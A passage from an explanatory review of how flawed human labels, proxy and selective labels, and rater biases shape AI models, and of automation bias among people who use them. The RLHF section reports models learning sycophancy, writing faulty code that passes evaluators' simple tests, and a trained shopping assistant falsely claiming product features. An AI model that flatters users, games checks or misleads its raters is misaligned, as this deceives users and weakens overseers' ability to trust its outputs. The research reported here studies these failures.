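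The network's answers were also much more lopsided than the human ones, so that comparison alone doesn't show that people trust AI more than they trust each other. Two further versions of the experiment separated these explanations by telling participants the wrong source. Participants shifted by 3.9 points when they saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and by 2.5 points when they saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. Both shifts were smaller than the 6.4 points in the original version, so both the content of the answers and the belief that they came from an AI seem to have contributed.

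An accurate AI had the opposite effect. In a second study, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, with feedback from three simple programs. After they worked with a program that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A program that overstated the percentage by about 25 points pushed their estimates up, from 0.6 points above the truth to 2.7. Participants believed the accurate program had influenced them more, although Glickman and Sharot found that the two programs had influenced them equally.

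The third study used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results were White men. Participants picked the most likely financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. They chose a White man in 32% of trials before seeing the generated pictures and in 38% afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

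Glickman and Sharot ran the chain only once, so they did not test what happens when a model learns again from people it has already influenced. They also did not test how long the effects lasted. Their network was small, so the 65% figure is not an estimate for today's systems. But the arithmetic behind it applies to any system, old or new, that has to turn a slight leaning into a single answer.

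### When experts disagree

The participants in the face study were members of the public, but experts can also label the same cases differently. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used labels from 11 intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had rated the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), based on six measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses, and no two of them gave the same set of ratings.

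Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a separate model on the labels of each of the 11 consultants, then ran the models on 2,600 records from a different intensive-care dataset. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and the highest was only 0.48. A patient's rating could therefore depend on which consultant had labelled the training data, even though all of them were highly experienced.

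The usual remedy is a majority vote, which works well against random slips but can turn a six-to-five split into a label treated as certain. In this study, Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a model on the majority vote of all 11 consultants and checked it against which patients had left intensive care alive and which had died. It did poorly, with an F1 score of 0.254, where 1 is perfect. When they took the vote only among consultants whose labels a model could reproduce well, the score rose to 0.438, better than almost all of the individual models.

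They call this quality "learnability" and recommend checking it before seeking a consensus. The check should remove people who apply rules erratically, but it can't remove someone who applies a wrong rule consistently, since that person's labels would be very easy to learn. The models from two of the consultants with the most learnable labels agreed with each other only slightly better than average, at 0.27, so the consultants did not reach the same answers by being consistent.

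There were only 60 training records and few patients in the most severe category, so some of the disagreement between models may come from the shortage of data. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the models performed poorly and that a larger study is needed. The consultants rated the records without AI suggestions. Such suggestions might have made them agree more often without making them more accurate.

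### Proxy labels

A model can also learn the wrong thing from labels that contain no mistakes if they are *proxy labels*, recorded quantities that stand in for the outcome one wants to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a framework for analysing such labels, treats the target outcome and its proxy as separate variables because past human decisions can affect each of them.

The best-documented case is from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. The program did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, assuming that sicker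 patients cost more.

The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But medical costs measure the care patients received, and Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons for the gap include transport, work and childcare, as well as mistrust and discrimination. Because the scores were based on predicted costs, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

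In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The models were otherwise similar, and each predicted the other's outcome reasonably well, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have shown a developer the consequences of choosing one label over the other.

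Human review did little to help. Doctors saw information about patients above a certain score and could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%. The doctors had access to medical records that could have revealed the problem, but the scores had already influenced which patients they considered.

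The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a label that combined costs with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. More recent work tries to find such labels before anyone builds a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used the health-cost example to test a method that compares possible labels on a small sample. With 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, the method could identify the label that minimised the bias. A developer must still think of a better label and have the data for it.

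### Selective labels

Sometimes a past decision determines whether a label exists. When a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on released defendants therefore learns only about people whom judges considered safe enough to release. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of employers, who learn only about the skills of people they hire, and lenders, who see repayments only from people they lend to.

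Missing labels don't always cause errors. If judges used only the information in the file that the model also receives, released and detained defendants with the same file would be comparable. But if judges also considered something outside the file, such as a supportive family in the courtroom, the two groups differ in a way that isn't recorded in the model's data. Some files may also be so alarming that judges never released anyone who had one, which leaves the model with no labeled examples of those files.

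A medical study from November 2026 shows that this can turn a model's predictions upside down. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, looked at acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the blood supply to the heart. Doctors often begin with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but only an invasive test can confirm the diagnosis. Some forms of the syndrome are clearly visible on an ECG and others may leave it normal. A model trained on patients who had the invasive test learns:

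probability of disease, given the ECG *and given that a doctor ordered the test*

The hospital needs the probability for patients whom nobody has tested yet. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that 10% of patients with a normal ECG have a form of the disease that the ECG can't show. Their symptoms lead doctors to test 90% of them, but only 5% of the other patients with normal ECGs. Among patients with an alarming ECG, 30% are ill and doctors test 90% of everyone:

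| | Normal ECG | Alarming ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who are ill | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Ill among those tested | 90 of 135 (67%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Ill among those not tested | 10 of 865 (1%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained on the tested patients will predict higher risk for those with a normal ECG than for those with an alarming one. This is correct for the tested patients, because a doctor who orders an invasive test despite a normal ECG usually has a good reason. Among the untested patients, for whom the hospital wants to use the model, those with an alarming ECG are at higher risk.

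Schubert and colleagues found signs of the same reversal in real data. They trained three ECG models on patients from an American emergency department who had undergone the invasive test, using treatment to restore blood flow as the label. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on tested patients, but did worse than chance, between 0.381 and 0.478, at predicting serious heart problems in untested patients over the next 30 days.

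The two scores refer to different outcomes, because untested patients have no diagnosis to compare with, and serious heart problems can have other causes. This difference alone could explain a weaker result, but it less easily explains a reversed one. A further experiment makes selection a more convincing explanation. Schubert and colleagues trained a separate model for each form of the disease, using data from a hospital in Chongqing, China, and applied the models to the same untested American patients. Models trained on three types of heart attack scored between 0.680 and 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, a form that can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Serious heart problems occurred within 30 days in 34.3% of the tenth of patients it rated safest, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk.

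One of the three heart attack types does not fully fit the pattern. It can also occur with a normal ECG, yet the model trained on it transferred well.

Statistical correction offers limited help. A common approach gives more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, this failed when the weights were based on the model's inputs alone, but worked when they also included the information that had prompted doctors to test. Real datasets may not contain that information. Schubert and colleagues recommend choosing a target that can be predicted from the model's inputs, or adding inputs such as symptoms and blood tests.

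Researchers can also ask experts what would have happened if the decision had been different. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose neurological recovery nobody could observe because of how doctors had treated them. It keeps the ordinary measures for patients whose outcome is certain and uses the experts' guesses for the rest. These guesses provide information that no record contains, but they are also human judgements, and the experts may share the beliefs behind the original treatment decisions.

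### Errors in the test

Wrong labels in a test set distort both the score of each model and the comparison between models. Goswami and colleagues cite an estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten datasets that researchers commonly used to compare models for images, text and audio. That estimate is for benchmarks of the early 2020s, but the effects of a similar error rate are easy to calculate for any test.

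If the errors are random and the task is yes/no, a perfect model scores 96.7%, and a model that is truly right 98% of the time scores about 94.8%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher on average. Systematic errors can give the worse model the higher score, as in the hospital's accuracy test described earlier. A lead of two or three points near the top of such a ranking may therefore mean a model is better, or that it has copied more of the labellers' mistakes.

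Many of the dental AI studies described earlier had this weakness, and selective labels can hide a model's errors in a similar way. Schubert and colleagues' three models would have looked useful if the evaluation had included only tested patients. No other evaluation is possible when a dataset contains only tested patients.

Developers can search for wrong labels automatically. Many of the methods that Goswami and colleagues describe train a model and flag the labels to which it gives a low probability, so that someone can remove or recheck them. This works for random errors, because a mislabelled scan stands out from similar scans with correct labels. When the errors have a pattern, these methods can flag the correct labels instead. For the faint lesions that doctors missed 60% of the time, the model would give "healthy" the higher probability and flag the 40% of labels that were right.

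## How do raters' misjudgements shape language models trained on human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a chatbot on raters' choices between replies, can pass weaknesses in their judgement directly to the chatbot.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes RLHF in three stages. The developer first trains a language model to imitate good example replies. Raters then compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and their choices train a *reward model*, which can score any reply. In the last stage, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. People don't rate the replies in this stage because that would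 cost too much.

Raters say which reply is better but not by how much, so the developer needs a rule that connects choices with scores. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

The reward model treats the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B as the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training searches for the rewards that best explain the raters' choices. If raters prefer A a share *p* of the time, the difference that fits is ln(p / (1 − p)).

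### How a flattering answer wins

Suppose a user asks a question that contains a mistaken belief. A correct answer is worth 1.0, and a wrong answer that flatters the user is worth 0.5. If raters judged only the worth of the answers, they would pick the correct one about 62% of the time. But flattery makes raters overvalue the wrong answer by 0.8, so they rate it at 1.3 and pick the wrong answer about 57% of the time.

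The fitted reward model now scores the wrong answer 0.3 higher, and its scores don't separate the effect of quality from that of flattery. A language model that maximises this reward gives the wrong answer every time, although the raters chose the correct one in 43% of comparisons.

The penalty for drifting softens this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a known result about the best trade-off between reward and penalty:

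new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(s × reward)

Here *s* is the strength of the training, and a larger *s* means a weaker penalty. In the example, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(0.3 × s), so the outcome also depends on how often the model flattered users to begin with:

| Strength of training (s) | Flattering answer 50% of the time before training | 10% before training | 1% before training |
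|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| 10 | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 98% | 80% |

A model that almost always corrects the user is less likely to learn flattery, because it produces few flattering answers for training to reinforce, but strong enough training can still make it flatter users.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several replies and keeping the one it scores highest. If one reply in ten is flattering, a batch of 16 has about an 81% chance of containing at least one, and in the example the reward model would select a flattering reply whenever one appeared.

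### How firm are raters' preferences?

Unlike the raters in the example, real raters may not know what they like. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI replies and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected reply as the one they had picked. Participants missed the swap 91% of the time. One participant chose a reasonable account of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", then praised the accuracy of the swapped-in reply, which described Lucifer as a planet.

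The result suggests that many choices are weakly held, and that asking raters to justify them is a poor way to check them. The original choices could still have been right, though, and people would presumably have noticed more swaps with both replies on screen.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistencies in two preference datasets leaned in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful or distressing work could cause raters to lean the same way by changing what they reward, but they have not yet tested this.

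Wu also trained reward models after swapping some preference labels at random. With a tenth of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few developers would investigate. The average difference in score between preferred and rejected replies was more sensitive, halving with about 16% of labels swapped for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. Errors did far more damage when Wu concentrated them on the closest comparisons, where raters are most likely to be unsure.

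When half of the preference labels were swapped, they contained no information. If a reward model trained on them picked its highest-scoring reply from up to 64, that reply was no better than a random one, as judged by a second reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the first model's scores for its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

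### Length, formatting and confidence

Testing whether a reward model favours a feature requires pairs of replies that differ only in that feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs by having a language model rewrite replies to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. They then reversed each change with a second rewrite, so that both replies in a pair had been rewritten and the side effects of rewriting would cancel out. They used 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

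The models tested preferred the list-like version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The training data partly explained this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two replies used a list or similar structure, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. These choices are not necessarily mistakes, because a list is often easier to read. They become a problem when a reward model favours lists for their own sake and training produces lists everywhere.

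Developers have tried to remove the preference for length, with mixed results. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a public ranking. They used school mathematics problems, where both short and long answers can be correct. Each model scored a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either similar in length or more than twice as long. The oldest model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but much better when the correct answer was the long one. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to avoid this bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

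Confident tone affected the reward models more uniformly. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. When the correct answer included this phrase, the models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the one without the hedge, although expressing doubt is the honest response to a question a system can't answer. Training a language model on such scores would reward it for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

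### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. Fein and colleagues measured it only on questions that a reward model could already answer. They added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the reward model still gave the correct answer the highest score. An ideal model would side with the user 0% of the time when the suggestion is wrong and 100% of the time when it is right:

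| Reward model | Sided with the user's wrong answer | Sided with the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. On those questions, selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made a language model more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the rest, it made the model less sycophantic. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which kind of reply the reward model scores higher.

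A count of the raters' votes may not predict that direction. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that reply is dangerously wrong. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But the average difference in reward is determined by the average of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the proportion of the time raters prefer agreement in each comparison. That average is below zero because the strong preference for correction in the tenth comparison outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the other nine, so correction scores higher on average.

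Raters who reward agreement with a false belief may find a supportive reply kinder, or they may hold the same belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the replies, and that separate raters would produce less sycophantic models. This is the familiar argument for using a second judge who makes different errors.

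Sycophancy is also harder to remove than the other biases. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. This reduced the length and hedging biases with little loss of general accuracy. The same method could not reduce support for users' wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less support for right ones. This is understandable because users are often right, and agreeing with them is then the correct reply.

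Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is 0.3 in the flattery example. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting both the false belief and the reply's agreement with it. They prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but do not test it in training.

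### Do models learn to convince their raters?

A wrong answer can win a comparison by flattering the rater or by hiding its mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary preference training teaches models to hide mistakes. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

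After training, people approved the model's outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people judged correct rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task and by 18 points in programming. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that people check programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, and its code was harder to read.

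The story result has since come into doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argued that serious flaws in the set-up could explain much of the effect. According to their full analysis on ICLR Blogposts, the training software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. As a result, training could only teach the language model to give answers that sounded right.

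When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer language model that reasoned step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the same model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately left the reward model unable to check the long document, since people with little time can't check one either. This is true of some rating work, but it limits the finding to cases where neither the rater nor the reward model can check the answer. The programming experiment holds up better. Its problem descriptions were also cut short in about a third of cases, but the critics would be surprised if this explained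 most of the effect.

A later experiment, reported in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with the original claim. It tested a shopping assistant before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Separate multiple-choice questions suggested that the model could still identify the facts almost as well after training, but its statements depended on them less.

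The assistant used a small model, and satisfaction before a purchase is an unusually bad measure of a good answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems, but consider it much less clear how far training on paid annotators' ratings does. Annotators can have instructions, time and reference material that a customer lacks.

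### Which faults come from the raters?

A reward model can have biases that didn't come from the people who supplied the comparisons. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* distinguishes label error, which comes from the limits of human judgement, from the reward model's own error in extending those labels to new replies. Asking people to judge the same pairs as the reward model can help distinguish the two.

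Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' preferences with those of people and found that the level of disagreement varied by feature. On list-like formatting, the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs, so they had mostly learned a preference that people share. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Flattery was in between, as the models chose flattering replies about as often as people did, but frequently on different questions. Across all five features and all the models tested, the disagreement rate was 39.4%.

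Retraining the reward models on extra examples that marked the vague or jargon-filled reply as worse brought them much closer to people's preferences on vagueness and jargon. It also slightly reduced their agreement with people on formatting and flattery, which they had not previously favoured more than people did.

Some of a reward model's leanings predate the preference data it is trained on. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which has already learned from vast amounts of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words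 about love and relationships.

Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from both starting points on identical comparisons. The models still differed, and the raters' choices can't explain why, because they were the same for both. The difference shrank with more data and faded after roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two at that point.

Replacing raters with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem either. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial language models as judges and found that they chose the flattering reply about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, better raters would mainly help with the faults that raters cause, such as rewarding agreement or missing errors they have no time to look for.

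### Giving less weight to biased comparisons

If some comparisons are more likely than others to reflect a known bias, a developer could trust them less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by changing the Bradley-Terry formula. Many versions of it multiply the difference in rewards by a number β, which describes how reliably raters choose the better reply. Developers normally use one β for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues calculate a separate one for each:

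β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

*D* is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ sets where trust begins to fall, and *k* sets how steeply it falls. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. Three suspect choices therefore have much less initial influence on the reward model than one sound choice. *D* is based on the choice the rater actually made, so a rater who avoids the bias in a tricky question keeps full weight.

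To test the method, Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, in which an early piece of information has too much influence. They simulated raters by marking the biased answer as preferred 75% of the time and the correct answer 25% of the time. Before preference training, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Ordinary preference training reduced this to about 1.8%, even though a quarter of the labels were correct. This is the same effect as in the flattery example. With the new weights, the trained model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time.

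How well the method worked depended on how accurately the judging model recognised each type of bias. For the 21 types it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the new weights improved results by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four types where its accuracy was close to chance, the improvement was at most one point. A judging model that shared the raters' bias would not detect it, so the biased ratings would not be discounted. The method also needed some questions with known answers, both to choose θ and k and to correct the judging model where it was consistently wrong.

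The simulated raters made textbook mistakes on questions with a correct answer, whereas real raters mix several biases with sound judgement and differences in taste. Horter and colleagues assume that a person who makes a biased choice has a true preference, which they would express if they reasoned more carefully. They acknowledge that letting a language model decide when people don't mean what they choose risks being paternalistic. Their assumption is easiest to defend for errors of logic or probability. When two raters want different things from a chatbot, giving one of them a low weight could suppress a legitimate view.

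## When do people accept a wrong AI recommendation?

Developers rarely know every mistake a model has picked up from its labels or raters, so the person who reads its recommendation is often the last one who could stop an error. In the 1990s, as computers were taking over more of pilots' mental work, psychologists began to study how people handle that job. Experiments since then have repeatedly found that people accept advice they had the means to reject, though how often varies widely with the setting.

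### Origins in the cockpit

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described flight computers that calculated fuel-efficient routes, diagnosed malfunctions, and recommended decisions or carried them out. Pilots had traditionally worked out what was happening by comparing several instruments. Now they could read a conclusion off one display, and the worry was that they would stop comparing.

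Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake people make when they rely on automated systems. In a *commission error*, someone acts on wrong automated advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire warning. In an *omission error*, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour in a scan that the software classified as clear.

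*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator. Half the students had an automated aid that watched for events and recommended what to do. The other half had only the instruments, which were always right. The aid was usually right, but occasionally it missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. When it did, the students with the aid responded correctly far less often than those without it, although their instruments showed everything they needed.

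*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested airline pilots instead of students, using scenarios with opportunities for the same two errors. Trying to make some of the pilots feel more accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. That feeling was not randomly assigned, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible. When the pilots later explained their decisions, some reported remembering supporting signals that had never appeared. An investigator who asks a pilot or doctor whether other evidence supported the computer may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

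### Why people defer to a system that is usually right

People accept wrong recommendations partly because they learn from a system's past performance. Someone who has watched a system give a hundred correct answers expects the next one to be correct. But a system that errs on 1% of cases has about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred cases without a mistake, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence against rare failures.

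Deferring also saves effort. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and her co-authors as saying that automated cues make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information or to work through all of it. Checking also catches fewer mistakes per hour as the system improves. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes and catches half of the system's mistakes. If the system errs on one case in ten, the reviewer catches one mistake per hour of checking, on average. If it errs on one case in a hundred, catching one takes ten hours. Whether that time is well spent depends on how bad the mistake would have been, but a busy person may start skipping the check.

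Limited attention also contributes, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) gives it the central role. In the reviewed studies, people monitored automation poorly when other tasks competed for their attention. This happened to both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not fix it.

People may also accept a wrong recommendation because no one feels fully responsible for catching errors. A doctor may assume that the developer tested the system thoroughly, while the developer assumes that the doctor will check each result. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the attempt to manipulate accountability in the pilot study failed.

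Sensible people can accept wrong recommendations for any of these reasons. Suppose that on a yes/no task a doctor is right in 80% of cases and an AI in 95%, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 230 times, and the AI will be right in 190 of those disagreements. If the doctor can't tell these disagreements apart, she will make the fewest errors by always accepting the AI's answer. That cuts her errors from 200 to 50, but she catches none of the AI's 50 mistakes, including 40 in cases she had judged correctly herself.

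To catch any of them without doing more harm than good, she has to know which disagreements are different. If *h* is the doctor's accuracy on a certain kind of case and *a* is the AI's accuracy on the same kind, then:

odds that the doctor is right when they disagree = [h / (1 − h)] × [(1 − a) / a]

When a doctor and an AI disagree, the odds favour the doctor only if she is more accurate than the AI on that kind of case. An AI that is right on 95% of all scans might be right on only 40% of scans with a certain faint lesion. If the doctor is right on 80% of those, the odds are six to one in her favour and she should overrule it. But a doctor who has heard only the overall figure will defer on the faint lesions too. Deferring to the AI is therefore sensible on average but lets through its systematic errors, because they occur in the kinds of case where its overall accuracy doesn't apply.

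### Complacency and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is close to *complacency*, which is a failure to monitor a system closely enough. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate the two by what the system does when it first fails after a long run of good performance. They attribute the person's error to automation bias if the system gives incorrect advice and the person follows it, and to complacency if the system gives no advice when it should have and the person doesn't notice. Other researchers count both errors as automation bias, and Parasuraman and Manzey treat automation bias and complacency as overlapping effects of how people divide their attention. Still, the difference can matter in practice. Reminding a radiologist to look more often would not help if she looked straight at a healthy patch of tissue and called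 it suspicious because the software did.

*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that about 75% of studies on the topic had found it, and that it was strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. Algorithm aversion leads people to reject correct advice (*underreliance*), while automation bias leads them to accept wrong advice (*overreliance*).

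The same person can trust an AI too little in one case and too much in another, because being suspicious of AI in general doesn't tell anyone which of its answers are wrong. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. Someone who makes both mistakes can ignore good advice in one case and become overconfident in the next because the AI agreed.

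Ignoring an AI system can be as reasonable on average as following one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. A nurse who learned to ignore the alerts would usually be right but would sometimes ignore a patient with sepsis.

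### Radiologists with a simulated AI

The best-known medical experiment on automation bias is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms to a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 incorrect.

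The first two columns of figures below are the radiologists' results. The third is a calculation of what they imply for a set in which 28 of 40 suggestions are right:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

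The fake AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time. By this estimate, the less experienced radiologists were right less often than the AI, and the most experienced were right only slightly more often. The inexperienced readers also rejected about one in five correct suggestions, so they were about as likely to correct a wrong suggestion as to reject a right one.

Inexperienced readers were especially easy to sway when the AI suggested a more suspicious category than the true one. Their average score on the study's measure of bias was 4.0 in these cases, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. In a clinic, this kind of error would lead to unnecessary follow-up tests.

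The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% compares radiologists' scores when the AI's suggestion was right with their scores when it was wrong. People often misread it as the damage that AI does, but the figures don't show how the radiologists would have done on the same images with no suggestion. The AI's help presumably raised some of the scores of around 80%.

The experiment's design also encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. A system that is wrong on 30% of cases would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time, so they had good reason to think it was more accurate than it was. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is convincing evidence that radiologists of every level can be misled, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens.

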